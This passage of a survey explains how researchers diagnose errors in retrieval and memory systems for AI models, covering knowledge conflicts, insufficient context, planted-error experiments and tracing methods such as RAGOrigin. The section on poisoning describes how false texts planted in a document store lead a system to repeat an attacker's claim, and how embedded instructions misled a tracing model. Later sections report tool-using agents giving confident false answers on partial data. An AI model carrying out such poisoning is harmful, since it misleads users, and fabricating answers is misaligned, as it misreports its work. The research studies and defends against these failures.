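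### Popular facts, wording and filler

Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether models are more likely to answer from memory when a fact appeared often in their training data. They repeated a 2023 experiment on world capitals, using 47,299 prompts and 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. Most developers do not publish their training data, so the researchers estimated each country's popularity from a general list of word frequencies. In 17 of the models, answers from memory were clearly more common for more popular countries. In Qwen3-32B, the largest model, popularity had almost no effect. The researchers suggest that a model trained on enough text may store even obscure capitals securely, or that the word list may not match Qwen3's training data well.

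Larger models answered from memory more often (rank correlation 0.53 across six types of fact). Post-training had no consistent effect. It raised the share of memorized answers by 21 percentage points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models and lowered it by 13 points in Qwen3.

The wording of the question could matter more than any of this. Asking Qwen3-14B to complete a sentence that began with "Of course", instead of asking it the question, changed its share of memorized answers by as much as 95 percentage points, though the paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 80.

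Elaborating on a false statement makes models follow it more often, but partly for reasons unrelated to the added text's content. When Fouilhé and colleagues replaced the single false sentence with a fluent passage of about 120 tokens elaborating on it, all 31 models followed the context more often, by a median of 19 points (range 1 to 57). When they instead kept the single sentence and inserted a similar length of text about plant cells before the question, Pythia-2.8B went from following the false statement 29% of the time to 93%. In some Qwen3 and Ministral-3 models, the same filler reduced reliance on the false statement, by up to 28 and 39 points respectively.

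Fouilhé and colleagues conclude that the balance between memory and context is not a stable property of a model. That a model usually relies on its documents is therefore weak evidence that it did so when it made a particular error, with one wording and one arrangement of text.

### Correct documents that do not help

The experiments above mostly set a false document against a correct memory. Feng, Chen and colleagues (2026) did the reverse in *Tracking the Limits of Knowledge Propagation*. They built 1,500 problems that require a model to combine several facts, such as finding the birthplace of the current British prime minister's spouse. They asked the model about each fact separately ten times, and counted the fact as known if the correct answer was the most frequent. Then they gave the model the facts it had failed on and asked the full question.

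This repair worked very well for some models. On the questions built from Wikidata, correct answers rose from 17.1% to 90.9% for Qwen-3 1.7B and from 49.8% to 93.7% for GPT-4.1-mini. For Llama-3.2 11B, they rose only from 32.6% to 34.0%, which is well within the margin of error.

A restoration test can fail to detect a missing fact. If the answer stays wrong after someone supplies the fact, the model may have lacked it and also be bad at using what it receives. For Llama-3.2 11B, most errors would look unrelated to missing facts, even though the model lacked many of the facts it needed, because supplying them only revealed another cause of error.

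To separate the two problems, Feng and colleagues had a grading model check whether the written reasoning was consistent with every required fact. In the programming problems, o4-mini's reasoning passed this check 77.0% of the time, but only 40.6% of attempts both passed and produced working code. Most failures came after the model had taken in the facts correctly. These errors count as misread information.

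Models also reached correct answers through incorrect reasoning. When given the facts, Llama-3.2 11B answered 34.0% of the Wikidata questions correctly, but its reasoning was consistent with all of those facts only 13.2% of the time. A model asked where the president's spouse was born might use a former president instead and still answer correctly because both presidents' spouses were born in the same place. A correct answer is therefore weak evidence that the model used the document.

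The rest of the prompt also mattered. When Feng and colleagues supplied the missing facts for 500 questions at once, Qwen-3 1.7B's rate of correct and properly grounded answers fell from 83.6% to 22.2%, while GPT-4.1-mini's stayed at 70.8%. A correct sentence that is enough to fix one model's error can fail to help another model that has to find it in a long list.

### Documents without the answer

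A retrieved document can be true, relevant and still not contain what the question needs. The researchers behind *Sufficient Context*, Joren and colleagues, gave this a precise definition. Let Q be a question and C the documents supplied with it. Then

A question paired with a context has sufficient context if and only if the question has a plausible answer given the information in the context.

The definition does not require A′ to be true. The altered policy with 14 days is sufficient, because a reader could take an answer from it. The kettle customer's delivery page is insufficient, because it contains no refund period. The label therefore helps to identify missing information but cannot distinguish a corrupted document from one that the model misread. Contradictory documents can also count as insufficient if nothing in them shows which statement to accept.

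The definition has the practical advantage that it can be applied without knowing the correct answer. Joren and colleagues labeled 115 difficult examples by hand and compared several automatic methods against those labels. Gemini 1.5 Pro, given one worked example, matched the human labels 93% of the time, while checking whether the text contained the known correct answer matched them 81% of the time. They then used Gemini to label questions from three public test sets, including Musique, where it labeled the documents insufficient for 55.4% of the questions.

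Models answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context correctly. This sounds paradoxical, but there are several ordinary explanations:

- Some questions have few possible answers. A model asked which of two bands has more members will be right half the time by guessing.
- The documents may supply part of a chain of facts while the model remembers the rest. One text listed the actresses in a film, and the model had to recall which role one of them had played on television.
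- The question may be ambiguous, and the model may guess the intended meaning.
- The model may have known the whole answer already, or one of the automatic graders may have made a mistake.

Joren and colleagues think prior knowledge explains most of these correct answers. It does not explain all of them, because some remained after the researchers removed the questions that the models could answer without documents.

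An "insufficient" label therefore doesn't establish that the model lacked the information, because the model may have stored the fact that the documents omit. A closed-book test of the same question can check for this, though such tests have their own weaknesses. Even then, the label applies to the whole question. If the documents supply one fact needed for the answer and memory supplies another, neither source is enough alone, though the two may be enough together.

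Models also abstained less often when given documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them, while Gemini 1.5 Pro dropped from 100% to 18.6%. Much of this change is appropriate, since the documents contain the answers to some of the questions.

Joren and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict wrong answers from the sufficiency label and the language model's confidence, and had the system abstain when the predicted risk was high. Among the questions it still answered, the share of correct answers was up to 10 percentage points higher than with confidence alone. The label did not help for Gemma 2 27B on Musique, where the model got few answers right and its confidence already predicted most of its errors.

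They also examined wrong answers to questions with sufficient context. Sometimes the document contradicted the answer key, and sometimes the model failed to combine facts it had been given. In a substantial number of cases, however, they found it hard to tell what caused the error, even though they could read the question, the documents and the answer.

### Naming the missing piece

Knowing that something is missing does not tell a search system what to look for. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, had a model name the gap before another model judged whether the documents were sufficient:

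1. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes five separate attempts to state what information is missing.
2. A program converts the five statements into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and picks the statement most similar to the others.
3. GPT-4o checks whether the documents contain that piece of information. If they do, the method labels the documents sufficient, and otherwise insufficient.

They used five attempts because single attempts were unreliable. For example, the model was given a text saying that Metallica's 2004 earnings had risen to $43.1 million because of a tour. In one attempt it treated this figure as the tour's earnings, and in another it responded that the figure might include other income.

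On questions about BBC news articles, the method judged sufficiency correctly 78.8% of the time, compared with 63.9% for the direct question that Joren and colleagues used, with GPT-4o as the judge. On the answerable questions from Musique, the figures were 71.9% and 64.9%. The final check corrected up to 37% of the errors left by the earlier steps, often by rejecting a gap the small model had wrongly identified.

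On a test set called FaithEval, the method was 57.6% accurate, compared with 78.1% for the direct question. The disagreement was largely about what "sufficient" means. For a question about what teachers are at high risk of, the test's creators had removed the sentence about burnout, but the remaining text still described occupational stress as a hazard of teaching, so the method classed it as sufficient. When Jain and Garimella told GPT-4o to reject inferences and require an explicit match, accuracy rose to 90.2%. They did not report results for the direct question with a similarly strict instruction, so this comparison favors their method. Whether information counts as missing from a document depends on how much inference the investigator allows.

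Step 3 can also go wrong when two pieces of information are missing or when the small model misidentifies what is missing. Suppose the shop's documents give the refund period for sale items but not for full-price items. If the small model identifies the sale period as missing, GPT-4o will find that period in the documents and wrongly label them sufficient.

A statement of what information is missing is more useful than a label alone, because someone can check the statement and search for the information. It resembles a self-diagnosis, but two models produce it together, and neither is explaining its own mistake. The check also covers only the documents, so it cannot show whether the answering model had stored the fact.

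### Tracing an answer to poisoned documents

In a poisoning attack, an attacker adds false texts to the collection that a RAG system searches, hoping that the system will retrieve them for a particular question and repeat their claim. *Who Taught the Lie?* (Zhang, Xin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that names Tim Cook as head of OpenAI. The paper's method, RAGOrigin, starts from a question and a wrong answer that a user has reported, and tries to identify the texts responsible. It needs access to the document collection but not to the inner workings of the model that answered.

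Testing each of several million texts would be impractical, so RAGOrigin first makes a shortlist. It ranks the texts by similarity to the question and gives them to the model in blocks of five. After each block, another model checks whether the first has repeated the wrong answer. The process stops once half of the blocks tested have not led to that answer.

Each text u on the shortlist then gets three scores. ES(u) measures its similarity to the question according to the search system. SC(u) measures how well a small language model can predict the question after reading the text, which is a second test of relevance. GC(u) measures how probable the wrong answer becomes when that model has the text as its only document. After putting the scores on a common scale, RAGOrigin averages them:

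RS(u) = (ES(u) + SC(u) + GC(u)) / 3.

Finally, a standard clustering procedure divides the shortlist into two groups by this responsibility score, and RAGOrigin labels the higher-scoring group as poisoned.

RAGOrigin classified 97% to 100% of texts correctly across nine kinds of attack and two large question sets, Natural Questions and HotpotQA. It flagged at most 3% of the harmless texts and missed almost none of the poisoned ones. This accuracy should be judged against a baseline, because poisoned texts make up a large part of the shortlist being classified. A rival method that missed every poisoned text on Natural Questions still scored 50% to 64%. RAGOrigin took about two seconds to trace one error.

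Zhang and colleagues also deleted the flagged texts and asked the questions again. Attacks on the five main question sets had succeeded 69% to 100% of the time, but after the deletion the system gave the attacker's answer at most 1% of the time. This is better evidence of cause than a high responsibility score. It shows that the deleted texts had produced the attacker's answer, but not that the system then answered correctly.

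An earlier tracing method, RAGForensics, used a language model to judge which of the suspect texts were responsible. It worked well against five of the attacks but missed more than half of the poisoned texts in the other four. Zhang and colleagues attribute the misses to instructions in the texts that misled the model. Similarly, when a model diagnoses its own error from the same context, whatever misled its answer may also mislead its diagnosis.

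RAGOrigin's main tests begin with errors that the researchers knew came from poisoning. The method's final step always divides the texts into two groups, so it would produce a set of suspect texts even for an error with another cause. If the shop's assistant read the wrong line of a correct policy, the method might well flag that policy, because it is similar to the question and contains the number 14. Someone therefore has to rule out other causes before using the method. Tran, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieved But Not Reliable*, add that tracing methods remain largely diagnostic and do not prevent attacks, since they start only after a bad answer has appeared.

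### Following a source without knowing it

As in the closed-book tests, the experimenters don't ask the model to explain its answer. If it says "London" after reading that London is the capital of Poland, they can conclude that the sentence changed its answer. But the model might not be able to identify the document as the source, just as people sometimes pick up a false date from a newspaper and later sincerely believe they have always known it.

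Asking a model whether it used its context or its memory is not enough to show that it can tell the difference, because it could usually be right by always giving the same answer. Pythia-2.8B followed the false statement 93% of the time with the filler text added. If a model with that record always claimed to have used its context, about 93% of its claims would be correct. But its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on context-based and memory-based answers, would be 50%, the same as for guessing.

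Conflict experiments can still provide labels for a better test. A researcher can run the same question with and without the false document, record whether the answer changes, and then ask the model what its answer depended on. The model's report should change when the dependence changes, even if the wording of the answer does not. Studies that ask models about their sources, or train them to report what they relied on (as the CREDIT method does), need such labels to score the reports.

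## Planted errors in retrieval and memory systems

The conflict experiments gave a model an altered document directly. But in a working system, information usually passes through several steps before the model answers, and a mistake at an early step may become visible only at the end. Researchers study such errors by inserting one at a chosen step, letting the system carry on, and checking whether a diagnoser can name that step. Two experiments from 2026 did this in detail, one with the memory of a conversational assistant and one with an agent that runs a series of searches.

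### Four stages of an assistant's memory

Jiang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *MemDoctor*, studied assistants that talk with a user over many sessions, in text and images, and keep written records of what they learn. They divide the work into four stages:

- Write turns each exchange into a record.
- Update compares the new record with the three most similar old ones, and either adds it or merges it into one of them.
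- Retrieve selects up to six records for a question.
- Answer produces a reply from those records.

The same model performs every stage, except for scoring the records during retrieval. The system logs each call and keeps all earlier versions of each record.

A stage is faulty if its input contains a fact needed for the answer and its output does not. The source stage is the earliest faulty one. Suppose a customer mentions buying a kettle at full price, and the shop's AI assistant records that it was on sale. Later, the assistant retrieves this record and gives the customer the 14-day refund period for sale items. The error is misread information at the writing stage, where the assistant had the customer's correct statement, and corrupted information at the answering stage, where it relied on a false record.

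Jiang and colleagues also traced natural failures. A system built on Qwen3-VL-4B, a small open model that reads text and images, got 467 of 1,711 questions wrong on a test set called Mem-Gallery. The researchers replaced each stage's output with a correct one and checked whether the system then answered correctly. In this way they traced 394 failures to a particular stage: 34% to retrieval, 18% to writing, 10% to updating and the rest to answering. The stages before answering therefore accounted for 62% of the traced failures, which is just over half of all 467.

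These proportions may not hold for other systems. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026), a test of how memory makes assistants defer to users, found that 61% to 62% of errors in three other memory systems came after the system had retrieved the relevant record.

### Control edits

For the planted errors, Jiang and colleagues used a larger model, Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B. They picked questions that the system answered correctly and whose evidence came from at most three exchanges. The same model then edited the records of those exchanges. Some edits removed the needed fact (omission) or replaced it with a plausible wrong value (distortion). Others removed what an image had shown, dropped a fact during a merge, or pushed the right records below the retrieval cutoff.

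They accepted an edit to the records only if it passed several checks. The question had to be correctly answerable from the original records but not from the edited ones. A distortion also had to produce the planted wrong value. Other questions about the same exchanges had to remain answerable, and the edited record had to read normally, with no hint that anything was missing.

The system then replayed the rest of the conversation with the edited record in its memory. Replaying can change an answer even if no fact changed, because any edit to a record alters the input of every later call. To measure this, the researchers ran each memory error a second time with a control edit, which usually reversed the order of the sentences in the same records and kept every fact. They counted only the difference:

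excess failure rate = (1/N) Σ (c_control − c_error)

Here N is the number of questions answered correctly before the edit, and c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The control has the same purpose as the unaltered continuations that Canale and Soulis subtracted in their replays.

Distortions led to wrong answers in 45% of cases, compared with 2% for their controls, a difference of 43 percentage points (95% confidence interval 35 to 53). Omissions led to wrong answers in 28% of cases, compared with 3% for their controls.

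The researchers also ran a restoration test on 267 wrong answers. They corrected only the planted fact in the final memory and asked again. The correct answer returned in 209 cases, and 3 answers stayed wrong. The other 55 changed by chance or also changed under the control. Without these checks, the researchers would have blamed the planted error for all 267 failures, although about a fifth seem to have had other causes.

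### How the errors spread

Jiang and colleagues followed each planted error through the later stages. Retrieval errors do not change the memory, so the column on what was still in memory does not apply to them.

| Planted error | Cases | Still in memory at the end | Wrong answer | Wrong after control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Omission | 130 | 65% | 28% | 3% |
| Distortion | 133 | 80% | 45% | 2% |
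| Image content removed | 12 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Fact lost in a merge | 11 | 73% | 45% | 0% |
| Right record not retrieved | 289 | n/a | 45% | no control |
| Distracting records added | 320 | n/a | 8% | 8% |

Some errors disappeared because a later merge restored the fact. Many others did no harm because another record or an image still contained the fact. Without such a backup, omissions raised the failure rate by 59 percentage points and distortions by 68. With one, the increases were 5 and 10 points. Backups existed for 62% of the omissions and 44% of the distortions, which partly explains why distortions caused more failures overall. If only 44% of the omissions had had backups, they would have raised the failure rate by about 35 points instead of 25.

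An error can also stay in memory after it has stopped appearing in conversation. In *When Errors Become Memories*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) replaced one of an assistant's replies with a wrong one and compared the next twelve turns with those that followed a correct reply. The error could persist through the assistant's memory or through a simulated user who built the next question on it. With Qwen2.5-7B, the planted error raised the share of erroneous replies by 58 percentage points one turn later but by only 4 points after twelve turns. It lasted longer in the assistant's memory and in answers to direct questions about the fact.

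Xiao and colleagues then repaired each route three turns after the error. Restoring the memory alone removed 70.2% of the remaining effect on direct questions, restoring the conversation alone removed 27.5%, and restoring both removed 98.3%.

### Searching backward from the answer

In MemDoctor's diagnostic procedure, the model that built the memory looks for the source of its own error. It does not see the correct answer, and it works backward through the stages:

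1. It lists up to four facts that the question needs and points to a retrieved record or image for each. If these facts support the answer it gave, it reports no error. If they support a different answer, the fault lies in the answering stage.
2. It searches for any missing fact among the lower-ranked records, down to the fiftieth. A fact found there points to retrieval.
3. It searches earlier versions of the records. A fact that only an earlier version contains points to updating.
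4. If no version of any record states the fact correctly, the fault lies in writing.

The procedure accepts a claim about a fact's location only if it can find the cited evidence in memory. It then repairs the diagnosed stage. For a writing error, the model rewrites the record from the original conversation, which it consults only at this step. The model then answers again, for up to three rounds, and keeps a new answer only if the evidence supports it.

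The diagnosis relies partly on these fixed checks. In one planted omission, the user had learned that well-placed warehouses cut lead time by 20–40%, but the edited record contained only "a significant amount". The model gave that phrase as its answer and, on reflection, found no error because the answer matched the record. A separate check found that the record lacked the figure, so the procedure traced the error to the writing step and recovered the figure.

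In an earlier version without these steps, the researchers told the 30B model that its answer was wrong, gave it the whole log, and asked it to name the faulty stage in one go. On 215 failures, 74% of its first diagnoses named the answering stage. Excluding yes-or-no questions, its repairs corrected 32% of failures, compared with 31% when the model simply answered again step by step. The first version that checked one stage at a time corrected 60%.

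On Mem-Gallery, the full procedure repaired 94 of the 4B system's 467 wrong answers and broke 44 of its 1,244 right ones, raising accuracy from 72.7% to 75.6%. It broke right answers because the model gets no feedback on which answers are wrong, so it has to examine every answer and sometimes finds a fault where there is none. Accuracy fell by 4.3 points on questions that the model should refuse because the conversation never covered them.

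The procedure also made a systematic mistake on a second test set, MemLens. Some of its questions ask for a total across several sessions. The model often listed the total as a required fact, instead of the items to add up. No record contained the total, so the procedure placed the error at the writing stage in 18 of 22 such diagnoses.

It is uncertain how much naming the stage helps beyond giving the model another try. Jiang and colleagues compared MemDoctor with Reflexion, an earlier method in which a model reflects on its attempt and answers again without naming a stage. They attached each method to two other memory systems, MuRAG and A-Mem, using an 8B model. On MemLens, MemDoctor raised MuRAG's score by 7.7 points and A-Mem's by 4.1, while Reflexion raised them by 4.6 and 2.1. On the larger Mem-Gallery, MemDoctor raised each system's score by about 1.5 points, while Reflexion raised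 MuRAG's by 0.9 and A-Mem's by 2.0.

### False records and absent ones

Repairs alone don't show whether a diagnosis was correct, so the researchers tested the 30B system on 247 planted failures with known sources. The model got no feedback in the first round. In up to four more rounds, they told it only that its earlier answers were wrong. It identified the stage where the failure originated in 67% of cases and recovered the right answer in 62%, including 67 cases in the first round.

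The 67% location rate is less impressive than it looks because a case counted as located if the model named the right stage in any round. With four stages and up to five rounds, a diagnoser that named a different stage each time would always reach the right one by the fourth round, unless the answer became correct before then.

Distortions were especially hard to detect. Without feedback, the model found nothing wrong in two thirds of them, compared with a third of all planted failures. The model can notice a missing fact, for example when a question asks for a number and the record has none. A distorted record contains a plausible but wrong number, so the answer agrees with the record, and earlier versions of the record may contain the same mistake. Checking the original conversation would reveal the mistake, but the procedure opens the conversation only after it has diagnosed a writing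 error.

Telling the model that its answer is wrong breaks this agreement but does not identify the false record. Across all planted failures, the model named the answering stage in about 60% of its diagnoses in rounds two to four. For distortions, the cited record still appeared to support the answer, so the model first attributed the error to its own reading.

Agents that use software tools show a similar weakness. Kraishan (2026), in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, planted faults in the tools of six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. When a tool returned an explicit error, the agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials, but when it returned a plausible wrong value, they did so in only 58.8%. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials with no planted fault. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) found that agents gave confident false answers in up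 to 38% of runs when tools returned partial data, but tended to admit failure when tools denied their requests outright.

### Locating an error without recovering the answer

In MemDoctor's planted-error test, the model located 68% of omissions but recovered the right answer in 30% of them. It located a smaller share of distortions (57%) but recovered the right answer more often (67%).

A model can correctly name the writing stage and still fail to restore an omitted fact, because it may rewrite the wrong record or leave out the same detail again. If a fact was distorted instead, the model may find the right answer in another record or an image without identifying the false record. Feedback could also help directly, since a model told that "14 days" is wrong can try another figure. These explanations are plausible, but the results do not show which of them apply.

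Deleting a corrupted record can turn the problem into one of missing information, because identifying a record as false does not recover what it should have contained. *StateWise* (2026) compared agents whose memory held a correct record, a corrupted one or none. Removing the corrupted record reduced harm, but the agents then lacked information they needed for the task.

### Faults in a chain of searches

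In *When Failures Propagate*, Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026) planted errors in agents that answer a question through several searches, each building on the last. For their test, AgenticRAG-FP, they take a completed run, insert a fault at a chosen search step, and have the agent redo every later step. If the new run fails, a diagnoser has to name the step with the planted fault.

In one example, an agent had to name the president of a country that set up a commission with Satyo Husodo's birth country. The agent first found that Husodo was born in Indonesia, then that the other country was East Timor, and finally that its president was Francisco Guterres. The researchers replaced "East Timor" with "Chris Harrison" at the second step. The agent continued and reported that its documents did not give the president's name.

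Pothuru and colleagues compared four main diagnosers:

- A coverage rule checks how much of the correct final answer appears in each step's documents, and names the first step that falls below a threshold.
- A language model acting as judge reads the run and names the earliest step that went wrong.
- A repair test redoes one search with clean documents, keeps the later steps as they were, and asks for a new answer. It names the first step whose repair brings back the correct answer.
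- A second repair test also redoes one search, but lets the agent carry out all the later steps again.

All four diagnosers received the correct answer, and none was diagnosing its own error. In the altered-fact experiments, the judge came from a different model family than the agent.

In the Husodo example, the coverage rule and the second repair test selected step one, the judge selected step three, and only the first repair test selected the correct step, step two. The table shows the share of failed runs in which each diagnoser selected the right step. The first three rows cover empty, irrelevant, false or outdated documents given to Claude Haiku 4.5. The remaining rows cover a single altered fact and combine results for Haiku and GPT-4o-mini.

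| Fault | Failed runs | Coverage rule | Judge | Repair, later steps kept | Repair, later steps redone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty documents, step 1 | 43 | 91% | 26% | 51% | not run |
| Faulty documents, step 2 | 36 | 0% | 25% | 25% | not run |
| Faulty documents, step 3 | 21 | 0% | 43% | 48% | not run |
| Altered fact, step 1 | 91 | 100% | 43% | 88% | 92% |
| Altered fact, step 2 | 51 | 0% | 49% | 59% | 14% |
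| Altered fact, step 3 | 35 | 0% | 57% | not tested | not tested |

The coverage rule scored 91% in the first row only because it named step one in 96 of the 100 failures with faulty documents. Documents from an early search seldom contain the final answer, so the first step usually falls below the threshold even if nothing is wrong with it. An overall score would have hidden this, since the rule was right in 39 of those 100 failures and the judge in 29.

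The second repair test's score fell from 92% for faults at step one to 14% for faults at step two, probably for a related reason. The test repairs the earliest step first and stops when the right answer returns. The fault was planted only in the agent's run, not in the document collection, so redoing everything after step one would also remove a fault at step two, and the test would wrongly identify step one as the source. Keeping the later steps avoids this, but if the agent based its later searches on the planted fault, repairing the first step leaves their misleading results in place and the answer may stay wrong.

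The samples are too small for firm comparisons. The failed runs with faulty documents came from only 22, 18 and 10 distinct questions at the three steps, and the sets of questions differed, so the rows do not show how accuracy changes with depth. For altered facts at step two, the difference between the judge and the first repair test was not statistically significant (p = 0.33). The researchers had no control in which the agent redid the later steps without a planted fault, so some of the failures may have happened by chance.

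The agents often recovered from an altered fact by themselves. They still answered correctly in 71% of runs with the fault at step one, 70% at step two and 27% at step three, though step three had only 48 runs. The planted value appeared in only 60 of the 177 wrong answers, so a wrong answer may look nothing like the false information that led to it. This makes errors harder to trace with methods such as RAGOrigin, which look for documents that make the wrong answer more likely.

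### Planted errors and natural ones

Diagnosers that find planted errors often miss natural ones. In *From Logs to Faults*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2026) gave two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, the logs of five RAG systems. When a planted fault took effect, the agents flagged the right stage in 80% and 87% of runs. On natural runs, they missed more than half of the faulty stages. Their F1 scores, which combine missed faults with false alarms, fell from 0.80 to 0.58 and from 0.82 to 0.52. Faults were rarer in the natural runs, which tends to lower F1 but would not by itself explain the missed faults.

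Planted errors can be easier to find because of their wording. In *Auditing Failure Attribution*, Xu and Gao (2026) trained a simple word-counting program that is given one turn of an agent's run at a time, so it cannot check a statement against earlier turns. It located 65.7% of planted errors but only 20.0% of natural ones. GPT-4.1, which was given all the turns so far, located 48.1% of planted errors and 54.5% of natural ones. The planted and natural errors partly came from different kinds of task, which may explain some of the gap, but in a larger set restricted to one kind of task, the wording still helped only with planted errors. MemDoctor's checks reduce this risk by rejecting conspicuous edits, but a model wrote the edits, so those that pass may still have a recognisable style.

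Training on planted errors may not teach a model to recognise its own mistakes, even when the planted errors closely resemble natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) trained three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on solutions with planted mistakes, each followed by an admission and a correction. On multiplication problems, Gemma-3 then recognised 83% of planted mistakes but only 20% of the natural mistakes made by a version of itself trained on clean solutions. The program that planted the mistakes could exactly reproduce 99% of a sample of those natural mistakes. Wu and colleagues suggest that natural mistakes depend on their context in ways that planted ones do not.

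Planting a falsehood also does not show whether the model had the correct information when it went wrong. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined 44 runs in which an agent relied on a planted falsehood and evidence against it eventually appeared. In only 17 runs did the evidence appear before the agent first used the affected fact, which means the agent also failed to use correct information it had. In the other 27, the evidence appeared only afterwards, so an investigator who ignored the timing could wrongly conclude that the agent had overlooked it.

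Natural failures may also have several causes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) examined 95 failed runs and found that in 34 of them a second, independent fault also contributed to the failure. In *MemTrace*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) add that a later step can still fail after someone corrects an earlier one. In either case, a restoration test could wrongly rule out a real cause.

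Jiang and colleagues planted one error at a time, so their results do not cover a false value that the assistant has written into several records. Such a value could pass every check that compares one part of the memory with another. Jiang and colleagues expect that finding it would require a signal from outside the memory.

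## Audits of failures that occurred on their own

Researchers know the cause of an error they planted, but when a system fails on its own, auditors have to infer the cause from the record of the run, which may include the question, the retrieved documents, the intermediate steps and the answer. The label they assign is a judgement unless a test that removes or restores the suspected information supports it. Auditors often skip such tests because rerunning a large system for every suspected cause takes a lot of compute.

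### Sixteen kinds of RAG error

*Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) audits a four-stage RAG system. The system splits documents into passages (chunking), retrieves the passages most similar to the question, reranks them with a second model, and gives the best ones to a language model that writes the answer (generation). The paper defines 16 types of error and assigns each to one stage.

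Errors before generation usually leave the answering model without a fact. One question asked why the Philippines is prone to typhoons. The passage with the answer referred only to "the country", so the search step ranked it as irrelevant and the model never saw it. Three of the eight generation labels bear most directly on how a model uses its information:

- Misinterpretation means that the model misuses the retrieved text. Asked what sentences two defendants had received, it gave one defendant's sentence correctly but answered for the other with a right to appeal within 30 days.
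- Parametric overreliance means that the model relies on stored knowledge instead of the documents. Asked for a company's total liabilities, it calculated $85 million using general financial knowledge.
- Abstention failure means that the model answers when it should decline. Asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, it found nothing on the subject and answered that the company had raised no funds.

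The "overreliance" example is a case of missing information, because the documents did not give the company's liabilities and the correct response was "Unable to answer". The label sounds like memory overriding a correct document, which would be misread information. Three other examples in the classification have the same correct response but different labels: abstention failure, oversized passages (a chunking error), and irrelevant passages ranked too high (a reranking error). An auditor could defend several of these labels for the same failure, since either a better filter or a more cautious model might have prevented the false answer.

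Leung and colleagues have no label for corrupted information because they exclude faults in the document collection. If someone had altered the shop's refund policy, an auditor using this scheme would have to give the resulting error another label. If the reference answer came from the same altered copy, the auditor would find no error.

To see whether a program could assign the labels, the researchers examined 406 answers that a language model had marked as wrong. They confirmed that 377 were errors and recorded the earliest stage at fault in each. Their automatic procedure, RAGEC, uses fixed rules to choose the stage. It assigns the error to generation if the answering model received enough of the relevant passages, and otherwise to the earlier stage that lost them. A language model then picks the type of error ten times, and the most frequent choice becomes the label.

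RAGEC agreed with the human label on the stage in 57.8% of cases and on the type in 40.3%. Always choosing retrieval as the stage would have matched the human label in 43% of cases. Of the 161 errors that people traced to retrieval, RAGEC assigned 40 to generation, so it treated a missing passage as a mistake by the model. Agreement among the ten votes does not rule this out, because all ten follow the same choice of stage. On the main English test, at least eight votes agreed for 76% of the errors.

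The researchers then used the labels to decide what to change. They split documents at sentence boundaries and passed more passages to the model, and errors fell from 832 to 534 on 3,108 questions. This is good evidence that many of the errors began before generation, though it does not show which individual labels were right. Errors labeled as generation errors rose slightly, from 272 to 288. Some of these may be on questions that used to fail because a passage was missing and now fail for another reason.

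### When the first matching check decides

Tian, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *RAGExplorer*, built a tool for comparing versions of a RAG system. It gives each wrong answer a single cause by running through a list of checks and stopping at the first that applies:

1. The question has no answer in the documents, but the system gave one (missing content).
2. The output broke the required format (wrong format).
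3. Less than 70% of the evidence sentences reached the reranking step (missed top-ranked documents).
4. Less than 70% reached the model's context (not in context).
5. All the evidence reached the model, and the answer was still wrong (not extracted).
6. A language model sorts the rest into answers at the wrong level of detail, incomplete answers, and "unknown".

If the search step finds nothing useful and the model also breaks the format, the tool records a format error. If the second check came last, the tool would record a retrieval error instead. The first check labels every wrongly answered unanswerable question "missing content", while Leung and colleagues have four labels for this kind of failure.

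The threshold is 70% because systems often answer correctly from partial evidence, but it can also hide missing information. If a question needs four sentences and only three reach the model, the failure passes checks 3 and 4, and the tool attributes it to generation even if the missing sentence caused it.

When each failure gets only one label, an improvement at one stage can look like a new problem at the next. An expert using the tool compared overlapping passages with non-overlapping ones. Accuracy was nearly identical, but the non-overlapping passages led to fewer failures at check 3 and more at check 4, because more of the evidence reached the reranking step and much of it then ranked too low to enter the context.

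Tian and colleagues also let the user remove a suspect passage and regenerate the answer. This is a removal test, but it needs a control in which the user regenerates the answer without removing anything.

### Evidence found and evidence used

*Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) traces the evidence for 293 claims from a document store to the final verdict. It separates retrieval from search control (deciding what to search for and whether to search again), judgement (reading up to eight passages and giving a verdict) and a set of fixed rules that check the verdict. The judge was Qwen 3.5, a small open model with 9 billion parameters.

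They checked each claim against two stores. The small store held only passages that human annotators had selected as evidence, so almost any search would find them. The full store held about 21 million Wikipedia passages or, for claims taken from real fact-checks, a large archive of web pages. The table covers errors made with a single search on claims for which the annotators had recorded evidence.

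| What happened to the recorded evidence | Small stores | Full stores |
|---|---|---|
| Not in the store | 0 | 37 |
| In the store but not retrieved | 0 | 28 |
| Retrieved but not passed to the judge | 2 | 3 |
| Passed to the judge, verdict still wrong | 56 | 20 |
| Technical failure | 4 | 2 |
| Total errors | 62 | 90 |

With small stores, the judge had the complete evidence in 90% of the errors, compared with 22% with full stores. The same model's errors would therefore seem to come mostly from misreading in one audit and from poor retrieval in the other. Part of the shift comes from a change of measure. For the web claims, evidence in the full-store audit counts as complete if the judge received a passage from each cited page, though that passage may not contain the relevant text.

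Pavlíček and colleagues caution that these categories show where the recorded evidence was lost but do not prove that the loss caused the error. The judge could sometimes reach the right answer without that evidence. Of 60 web claims with at least one cited page missing from the full store, it still got 23 right.

To test search control, they replaced the single search with procedures that planned questions or searched again when evidence seemed insufficient. In the full stores, two of these procedures found complete evidence for at most three more claims in each of the three test sets, and none of the procedures recovered the accuracy lost by moving to the larger stores. The samples were too small to rule out gains of a few percentage points.

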